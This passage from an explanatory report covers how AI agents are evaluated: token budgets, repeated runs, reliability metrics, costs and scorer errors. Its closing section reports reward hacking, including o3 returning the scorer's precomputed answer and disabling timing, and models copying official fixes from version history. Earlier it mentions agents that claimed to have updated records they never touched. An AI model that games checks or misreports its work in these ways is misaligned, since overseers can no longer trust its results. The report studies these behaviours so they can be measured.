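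The true growth could be steeper, because tasks that no agent solved within its budget are missing from the data. *Think Fast* (2026) compared whole models instead of single tasks and counted only reasoning tokens. It found that a time horizon ten times longer went with about 15 times as many tokens. At that rate, a task eight times longer would need nearly 12 times as many.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

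An evaluator can use 10 million tokens on one long run or on ten runs of 1 million each. A long run gives the agent time to follow a chain of evidence and correct its mistakes. Separate runs give it fresh starts, which help if it tends to commit early to a wrong idea.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs at the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the short runs succeeded. Ten short runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent, but the score on SWE-Bench Pro rose only from 67.3 to 70.1 per cent. The exam questions need no tools and little preparatory work, whereas a short coding run may end before the agent has understood the program. Newer models gained less from the short runs, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long run.

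*When Agents Slow Down* gives a way to find the point where starting new attempts becomes a better use of tokens than continuing a long run. It scores solutions with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If an agent makes 11 independent attempts at a task, the best of them is ten times as likely to be among the first ten as to be the eleventh. The best of ten attempts therefore beats a single attempt at odds of 10 to 1, so using ten times the tokens on independent attempts always adds 400 points. Once a long run gains less than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, new attempts are the better choice. In the paper's experiments, every agent kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but the gains eventually fell below this rate.

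This assumes that someone can tell which attempt is best. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often can't, even when one of their own attempts is right. If the equipment agent produces ten diagnoses and one is correct, a technician has to test up to ten parts. An attacker trying to break into a network may not have this problem, since a successful attempt is obvious.

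### Finding the right budget for the equipment agent

The company doesn't need a separate set of runs for every budget. It can set one high limit, run each of the 40 machines five times, and record how many tokens each run had used when it gave its diagnosis. To get the score for a smaller limit, it counts every run that hadn't finished by then as a failure. This could give the following invented results:

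| Token limit per run | Correct diagnoses (of 200 runs) | Average cost of a run | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 10 (5%) | $0.60 | $12.00 |
| 5 million | 40 (20%) | $1.10 | $5.50 |
| 10 million | 60 (30%) | $2.00 | $6.67 |
| 20 million | 70 (35%) | $3.50 | $10.00 |
| 40 million | 76 (38%) | $6.50 | $17.11 |

The company then plots the scores against the token limits, spacing the doublings evenly, and checks whether the capability curve is still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the slope at the end by dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, which gives the gain per tenfold increase. They treat a curve as levelling off when this slope is below 1 point. The company's agent gained 3 points, so its slope is about 10 points, and the company should report that the agent can diagnose *at least* 38 per cent of the machines.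 With only 200 runs, though, one extra success adds half a point to the score and 1.7 points to the slope, so the company would need more runs to apply the 1-point threshold.

The security company Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success. This usually falls at first, because very small budgets produce almost no successes, then rises as the agent uses more tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. Here it is lowest at 5 million tokens, where the agent solves only 20 per cent of the machines. That may be a sensible limit for everyday use, but an evaluation that stopped there would badly understate what the agent can do.

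Agents may also behave differently when they know their limit. METR's harness shows the agent how many tokens remain, and an agent that is running out may rush to submit something. A few runs with the smaller limit in place would show whether the calculated scores are right.

To compare two agents, the company needs their scores at the same budget. A rival that scores 35 per cent with 40 million tokens is behind this agent at that budget, but would appear to be ahead if compared with the 30 per cent in the 10-million row. The company could match the agents on tokens or on money, and the choice can change the winner. Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 on eight of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks. It was among the most efficient models on three of the eight when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars. Prices also change quickly, and o3's had fallen by 80 per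 cent since its release.

### Comparing the cost with a person's

METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon to compare agents and people on equal budgets. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget, and the person would achieve more on a larger one.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It used interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates of the work behind each record to estimate that a 1 per cent speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run on tokens and experiments.

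GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains vanished when METR timed the results again. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a horizon of $3,300, meaning that it achieved a speedup of about 1.3 per cent for $3,300, the same amount a person would have charged. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the rest came from shortcuts, such as stopping the training as soon as it first reached the target.

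The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models changes at the lowest cost. METR's harness was also inefficient, with experiments accounting for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, although METR doubts that a better harness would have changed the horizons much. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test later models such as Claude Opus 5, so the figures don't describe today's best agents.

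The method suits problems where progress is smooth and easy to measure, such as reducing training time, measured in seconds. It is harder to apply to the equipment agent, which either finds the fault or doesn't. It covers only agents that work alone, but many researchers use agents as assistants. It also assumes that agents' progress slows sooner than people's as spending rises. If an agent stays ahead at every budget, the two curves never cross and it has no expenditure horizon. METR would then report what the agent spends on each 1 per cent of improvement, as it already does for people.

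## Choosing how many runs to make and measuring reliability

Suppose each of the equipment agent's 200 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, no step affects another, and a single wrong step ruins the diagnosis. The agent then succeeds in 0.99²⁰⁰ of its runs, or about 13 per cent. If the chance per step rises to 99.9 per cent, it succeeds in about 82 per cent of runs. Someone who tested only single steps would see almost no difference between these two agents.

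Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the same calculation to find how many steps an agent can complete:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

Here *p* is the chance of getting each step right and *s* is the success rate the user wants for the whole run. If *s* is one half, *H* is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. A gain that looks small on a short test can therefore let an agent complete runs ten times as long at the same success rate.

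### Recovering from errors and adding to them

Real agents recover from some of their errors. GPT-6 Astra would have had practically no chance of getting through the 3,336 calls of its Portal run with 99 per cent accuracy per call and no recovery. An agent that errs in 1 per cent of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors is as likely to complete a 200-step task as one that errs in 0.1 per cent and repairs none.

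Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

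Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already wrong. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. Even with no errors in the record, models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less prone to this.

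Reasoning models largely did not show the effect. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps of the task in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best. The finding is therefore weak evidence about today's agents, nearly all of which reason before they act. The effect also differs from what happened in the pump run, where the agent misread a part number but made no new mistakes in the later steps.

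### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the simple chain to METR's data, counting minutes of human work instead of steps. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one parameter fewer. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, from which the model would imply 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time.

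Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out. Its shape parameter is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant and below 1 if the risk falls over time. Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and a value of 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord was persuaded by this result and withdrew the assumption of a constant rate.

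He may have withdrawn it too soon. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this kind can't show whether risk falls within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose risk stays constant within each task, but half the tasks are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each hour, and half are hard, with a 50 per cent chance.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Constant rate starting at 70% |
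|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 24% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 6% |

The average success rate falls more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy half, a possibility Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. The average would also fall more slowly if the agent became less likely to fail as it went along.

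Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as passing a two-hour task once, because both involve two hours of the same risk. If the risk falls with time, passing the one-hour task twice is harder, because each run includes the first hour, when the risk is highest. If an agent passes two one-hour runs more often than it passes a single two-hour run, its risk should therefore be rising with time.

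Zhao looked for this in METR's records and found no clear sign of falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the results suggested a rising risk. The newer data are less clear, since none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones. If long tasks are harder per hour, the results would look the same even if the risk never rose within a task. To settle this, someone would have to cut the same task off at several lengths and run each version many times.

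### Three ways to count successes

The average success rate is the share of all runs that pass. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Two agents with the same average can differ enormously on the other two:

| | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a 60% chance on every machine | 60% | 99% | 8% |
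| Agent that always solves the same 60% of machines | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A company that ran each machine once couldn't tell these agents apart. It could easily do so with five runs, because the first agent would get the same result all five times on only about 9 per cent of machines.

Most agents fall somewhere between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, on which GPT-4o averaged 61 per cent on retail tasks and had a pass^8 of 25 per cent. If it had had a 61 per cent chance of passing each task, its pass^8 would have been 2 per cent. Evaluators therefore shouldn't estimate pass^k by raising the average to the power *k*. They usually calculate, for each task, the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run passed, and then average over the tasks. For example, if the agent solves a machine in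 four of five runs, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 for that machine is 60 per cent.

The right measure depends on whether the user can discard failed attempts. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested whether agents could exploit 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It ran each agent three times per bug and credited it with anything it achieved in any run, which makes sense because an attacker can discard failures. Claude Mythos Preview got as far as running its own code on 18 bugs, typically in two runs out of three. For a technician who acts on the equipment agent's first answer, pass^k is the better measure.

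Requiring repeated success also shortens the time horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which there is a 50 per cent chance that all four runs succeed is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary single-run 50 per cent horizon. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to about 7 hours.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on open-ended tasks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and Princeton also found that their token use varied widely between runs. The variation in token use makes it hard to set a budget from one or two trial runs.

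### Reliability on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks to see how reliability changes with task length. They divided the tasks equally among software engineering, web research and document processing, and among four lengths, from under 5 minutes of human work to over 2 hours. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each task in each of two harnesses, completing 23,392 runs.

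| Human time | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The type of work mattered more than these averages suggest. With partial credit for finished subtasks, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, while scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long. For the maintenance company, the number of tool calls may therefore be a better guide to reliability than the hours a technician would need.

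A short test could also lead a buyer to the wrong model. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks (94.9 per cent) but came fourth on the longest (66.7 per cent). Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about a point apart on the shortest tasks and 20 points apart on the longest.

Some of the paper's other conclusions are weaker. It defines reliability by pass^k, but its main curves show average success. It also reports that the best models' results vary much more on long tasks than on short ones, and treats this as a sign of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success, and this grows as *p* falls towards one half. Qwen3 32B's success rate fell from 72.7 per cent on the two shorter groups of tasks to 48.8 per cent on the two longer ones. That drop alone multiplies the variance by 1.26, the same figure the paper reports, so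 the measure seems to add little to the average success rates.

The harness stopped each run at 120,000 input tokens, so this limit may account for some of the decline with task length. In a trial version of the study, three models on free accounts used up their daily allowance after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success by up to 15 per cent. Running the tasks in random order would have spread the missing runs across tasks of all lengths.

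### More runs or more machines?

If the equipment agent tries each of the 40 machines once and solves half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 points. The company can then be 95 per cent confident that the agent's success rate on similar machines lies between about 35 and 65 per cent. Five runs per machine might narrow this a great deal or not at all, depending on where the variation comes from:

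Standard error = √((*V*ₜ + *V*ᵣ / *m*) / *n*)

*V*ₜ is the variance between tasks, and *V*ᵣ is the variance between runs of the same task. The number of runs per task is *m*, and the number of tasks is *n*. At a 50 per cent success rate, *V*ₜ and *V*ᵣ add up to 0.25. Increasing *m* reduces only the uncertainty that *V*ᵣ adds to the average score.

The mixed case below is based on GPT-5's pattern of results on tasks near its horizon. In this case, the agent always solves a third of the machines, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest.

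| Design | All variation between runs | Mixed case | All variation between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 machines, 1 run each | 7.9 points | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 40 machines, 5 runs each | 3.5 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 80 machines, 1 run each | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 200 machines, 1 run each | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the mixed case, going from 40 runs to 200 on the same 40 machines reduces the error by only about one point. Doubling the number of machines reduces it by more than two points and needs only 80 runs. Even unlimited runs on the original 40 machines would leave an error of about 6.5 points. Each new machine takes extra work, though, because a technician has to find its fault and someone has to photograph it.

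Repeats are more useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same 40 machines. If the company only wants to know which version does better on this set, differences between machines add no error, and only the variation between runs matters. In the mixed case, making five runs instead of one reduces each version's error on this set from 4.6 points to 2.0. A difference of 10 points would then probably be real for these machines, though the other version might do better on another 40.

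A single run can give a misleading score even on a large benchmark. According to the AI company TinyFish, researchers at KTH in Stockholm made 60,000 runs on SWE-bench and found that the score from a single run could vary by up to 6 points. Developers often announce improvements smaller than that. A model judge can add more variation if it scores the same answer differently on different occasions.

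The company can't estimate pass^k from one run per machine, so it needs some repeats. If it has a budget of 200 runs, five runs on each of 40 machines is a reasonable way to measure reliability. If it only wants the average, it should find more machines.

### What the runs cost

If each of the 200 runs uses 20 million tokens, at an assumed $2 per million, the total cost is $8,000, or $40 a run. The company's budget table lists $3.50 a run for the same limit. This lower figure allows for runs that finish early and for the discount that model providers give on stored text the model processes again at each step. Lee and Brumley found that this discount could halve the cost. About 99 per cent of the stored text qualified when they sent requests directly to the model providers, but none did when they went through an intermediary.

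ExploitBench reports widely varying costs. A run with Mythos Preview averaged $203.93, so three runs on each of 41 bugs cost about $25,000. GPT-5.5 averaged $51.40 a run in the same harness, or about $6,300 for the set, but only about $10 a run in Codex. MiniMax M2.7 cost 77 cents a run, though it never got beyond triggering a bug. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton-led team, put the cost of evaluating several agents on ExploitBench at tens of thousands of dollars each, excluding engineering work.

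Other evaluations are much cheaper. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well agents find security flaws, cost $6,973 for 500 runs by five agents, with a median of $10.95 per run. Khanal and colleagues estimate that their runs cost $80 to $120 in total, or about half a cent each, which is about 1/40,000 of the cost of a run with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

Runs also take staff time. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure a model's time horizon. This should take about a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. If a technician at the maintenance company needs ten minutes to check each diagnosis, checking 200 runs takes about 33 hours.

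### Stopping when more runs add little

Evaluators usually set the number of runs in advance and repeat every task equally often. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free program that continues testing only where the results are unclear. Pilditch (2026) explains the method in *Knowing When to Stop*. After each batch of runs, the program calculates a credible interval for each task and another for the whole group of tasks. A credible interval is a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, by default 97 per cent. The program calculates these intervals with a statistical model that combines information across tasks but lets their success rates differ.

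Testing stops when the interval is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide, or when it has stopped shrinking, so more runs would add little. If the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, the program treats the interval as five times wider than it is. This makes testing continue for longer, which is useful because a single success may be what a safety evaluator is looking for.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions repeated ten times. He let every run finish and recorded when the program would have stopped. Stopping at those points would have saved 57 to 97 per cent of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Savings were smallest for scores in the middle of the range, where results vary most. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends that evaluators also begin by letting every run finish, with the program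 only reporting what it would have saved, and notes that tasks must come in random order.

The questions were short, though, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from evaluations with fewer tasks or repeats. In the company's mixed case, the 97 per cent interval would still be about 29 points wide after all 200 runs, so the first rule would never apply to the group. The second might, but the estimate could still be imprecise even if further runs on these machines were pointless. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94 per cent of the time did so only about 80 per cent of the time.

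A cruder version of the idea is to run the agent twice on each machine and do more runs only where the results differ. This would badly distort a measure of reliability. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success on a machine gets the same result twice 52 per cent of the time, so about half of such machines would look consistent and get no further runs.

### Is 50 per cent too low a bar?

METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected that the headline figure requires only 50 per cent success. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a chart with that threshold doesn't address it at all. He also rejects the claim that Mythos had outgrown METR's tasks, since it would still have plenty of room to improve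 on them if METR required 80 or 95 per cent success.

METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon. It explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. An evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row on separate tasks to be 95 per cent confident that an agent succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time, and METR's whole suite, with tasks of every length, has 228. A few broken tasks would also distort a 99 per cent horizon much more. If 1 per cent of the tasks had faulty scorers that failed correct work, a perfect agent would score 99 per cent.

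Nor can METR simply read the 99 per cent horizon off a curve fitted to its existing tasks. For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, the three curves give very different answers:

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's curve, with *b* = 0.6 | 3.2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Weibull, with shape 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

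The estimates differ by a factor of about 2 at 80 per cent and about 17 at 99 per cent. Ord compared only the Weibull and METR's curve, each fitted to METR's data, found a twentyfold gap at 99 per cent, and concluded that these horizons are deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling those two curves apart at failure rates around 0.01 per cent would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

Marcus is therefore right that a 16-hour horizon shows almost nothing about what an agent can do 99 times out of 100. It is harder to tell whether such reliability is improving. METR expects it to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. Hamilton found little connection between the shape of the curve and a model's capability, which fits this expectation. The Princeton tracker's results suggest otherwise, although it measures consistency on particular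 benchmarks and not the length of task an agent can complete.

An agent with a low success rate can still be useful if its answers are easy to check. If the equipment agent names the right part half the time, it saves work when a technician can test that part in two minutes, but probably not when the technician has to order a $900 motor to find out.

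## Scoring the outcome

Checking every run of a large evaluation by hand takes days, so most evaluators use an automatic scorer, but it can be wrong. For example, if the equipment agent answers "the capacitor has lost capacitance" and the technician's record reads "bad run cap, replaced", a program that compares the two strings will mark the correct diagnosis wrong.

### Four ways to score a run

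| Method | In the equipment example | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Match the final answer | Compare the named part with the technician's finding | Fails correct answers in unexpected words and passes lucky guesses |
| Check the state left behind | Look for the spare-part order in the database | Overlooks anything the designer didn't think to check |
| Compare the path | Compare the agent's tool calls with a technician's | Fails agents that took another valid route |
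| Ask a model judge or a person | Have someone read the diagnosis and decide | Judges vary and may believe false claims, and people are slow |

State checks are useful because agents sometimes report actions they never took. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026), which uses test software from the author's own company, describes agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool for it. Screenshots can also mislead. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a screen may show edited text that the agent never saved, which checking the file would reveal.

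Even a careful state check can mark a successful run as failed. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reviewed runs on OSWorld-Verified, a set of computer tasks scored by scripts. It reported no mistakes among the runs that the scripts had passed, but two reviewers found 37 and 35 wrongly failed runs, including 34 that both identified. Most of these errors occurred because a task had several valid solutions or ambiguous instructions.

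Coding benchmarks usually run tests on the finished program, and this method has similar flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests were too narrow, such as one that required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. Others were too wide, such as a set that checked fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

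About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. If none of these can be solved from its description, an agent can score at most about 84 per cent without cheating, and the best published score was already 80.9 per cent. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark, partly because of these flaws and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

Tests can also pass work that isn't good enough. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that agents working on 18 real programming tasks often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as written, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

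Comparing paths is the strictest method when many routes are valid. It makes sense when the route itself matters, such as when the agent must tell the technician to disconnect the power before opening a panel. Otherwise, an agent can lose marks for finding a better solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but failed because the designers hadn't anticipated it.

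Suppose the company also wants a photograph with an arrow pointing to the failed part, and a two-page repair report. A program can confirm that the file contains an arrow. Given the part's coordinates, it can also check where the arrow points, but it still wouldn't detect that the arrow covers the label. It can find the part number in the report, but it can't determine whether the explanation makes sense. For reports, Anthropic suggests checking separately whether the sources support each claim, whether the report includes the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative. A model judge can do much of this, although even experts may disagree about whether a report is thorough.

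### The July 2026 audit of tool-calling benchmarks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts checked the official scores for 496 tasks from four benchmarks. They read the full record of each run, which took 89 hours, or nearly 11 minutes per task. They disagreed with the official score on 92 tasks, or 18.5 per cent.

| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements |
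|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench Retail | Database state and checks on the agent's messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge looks for expected claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Function calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The disagreements fall into several classes. The examples that involve the equipment agent are invented.

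| Class of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Brittle matching | BFCL failed runs over differences in punctuation |
| Over-specified state | BFCL compared whole records when only some fields mattered |
| Fixed path | The equipment agent reads the capacitor's value in a distributor's data sheet and fails because the reference run used the manual |
| Wrong answer key | tau2-bench expected a total that included cancelled flights |
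| Reward for the wrong thing | tau2-bench passed an agent that hadn't done what the customer asked |
| Changing rubric | LiveMCPBench's scorer writes new criteria for every task each time it runs |
| Inconsistent judge | The same borderline run can pass once and fail the next time |
| Imagined completion | A judge passes the equipment agent for ordering a part, although no order exists |
| Answer-only scoring | A judge passes a correct diagnosis without checking that the agent opened the photographs |
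| Departure from the published method | LiveMCPBench's default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than its paper recommends |

In one task, the answer key was wrong. A customer canceled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. Its tool calls and the final database were also correct, but the scorer searched the reply for "1628" and failed the run. (The paper lists this case under tau2-bench Retail, although it concerns flights.) In another task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without using the return tool. The scorer passed the run because the database was unchanged, which was the expected result.

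Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same set-up. Scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent (55 to 73 of the 95 tasks), with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The best and worst runs differed by 18.9 points, but two runs picked at random would typically differ by about 6, which is still enough to reorder a close leaderboard. The agent started afresh each time, so this variation comes from both the agent and the judge. Isolating the judge's variation would require scoring the same finished runs repeatedly.

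The paper's remedy, used in its own benchmark Tool-Veritas, is to check the state with programs before using a model judge. The programs verify facts such as whether a file or calendar event exists. The judge scores only what they can't, such as whether the agent explained itself clearly, and it can't overrule a failed state check. Across 70 tasks and six models, the combined scorer agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5 per cent). In all 19 disagreements, it had failed a run that the experts would have passed.

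This is encouraging, but the same team designed both the tool and the tasks used to test it, and tasks written for state checks should suit a scorer that uses such checks. The team accepts that the comparison with the other benchmarks isn't controlled. The experts judged only 55 of the 420 runs to be failures, so although no false passes were found, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. The audit used a single model on each benchmark, and BFCL supplied 40 per cent of the tasks, so 18.5 per cent isn't a general error rate for such benchmarks.

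### How scorer errors change a score

Suppose the company's scorer fails 15 per cent of true successes and passes 5 per cent of true failures. If the agent's true success rate is *p*, the score will on average be

0.85*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*).

An agent with a true success rate of 60 per cent scores 53 per cent, and one with a true rate of 10 per cent scores 13 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 40. About a third of the weaker agent's passes are false.

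Real judges can be much less accurate. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, and its own Universal Verifier with human labels on 140 runs by a web agent. The last two columns below apply the formula to each judge's error rates.

| Scorer | True successes failed | True failures passed | A true 60% appears as | A true 10% appears as |
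|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's (invented) | 15% | 5% | 53% | 13% |
| WebVoyager's judge | 24% | 45% | 64% | 48% |
| WebJudge | 33% | 22% | 49% | 27% |
| Universal Verifier | 32% | 1% | 41% | 8% |

WebVoyager's judge gives the estimate closest to the true success rate of 60 per cent, but only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. For an agent that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, it would give an estimate of almost half. The Universal Verifier badly underestimates the better agent's success rate, but it separates the two agents better than either of the other judges.

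If the error rates are known, the company can reverse the formula by subtracting 5 points from the score and dividing by 0.8, which turns 53 back into 60. This correction makes the margin of error 1.25 times as wide, and it works only if the scorer has the same error rates with every agent. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent that exploits the scorer, so that 20 per cent of its failures pass, will score 52.5 per cent. An agent with a true rate of 55 per cent that does not exploit the scorer will score 49.

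Scoring errors distort measures of reliability even more. If the scorer fails 15 per cent of correct runs at random, an agent that always finds the fault will have a pass^5 of 44 per cent. If the scorer passes 5 per cent of incorrect runs at random, an agent that never finds the fault will have a pass@5 of 23 per cent.

### Reward hacking

A scorer checks a proxy for success, such as a passing test, and an agent can sometimes satisfy the proxy without doing the work. A model that answers in one step can do little more than guess or bluff, but an agent with tools can read files, look for the scorer's code, alter the tests or search for someone else's solution. In 200 calls, it has time to try several of these. The equipment agent, for example, might discover the technicians' findings in a folder that someone forgot to delete. Longer tasks are also harder to complete honestly, and they produce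 more work for the scorer to check.

The clearest examples in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) came from o3. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, the model wrote code that found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated. The code also disabled part of the timing, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because the agent could see the scoring code there. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used a different harness for them.

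Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. When METR showed o3 its own plan for the graphics-chip task and asked whether it followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" all ten times. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat didn't help much. According to a table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), it planned a hack in 80 per cent of runs both with the original instructions and when told not to cheat, and in 95 per cent when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. METR made only 20 runs with each prompt, so the increase may be due to chance.

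Cheating became a bigger problem for measurement as tasks grew longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks that take people 8 hours or more. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested attempted to cheat in some cyber runs, but the rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

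A September 2026 audit covers 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had model judges look for what they call unearned passes. They counted a pass as a hack only if the transcript showed a specific exploit, evidence of intent, and a connection to the score. These are their results for the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro V1.0:

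| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed hack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In most cases, the agent copied the official fix from the project's version history, which the designers had left in the environment. The researchers didn't give every model the same access to the history and the internet, so they don't attribute the recent drop in hacking to better alignment. GPT-5.6 Sol hacked 71 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer tasks than Sol did, so a strong agent could probably solve most of the 71 honestly.

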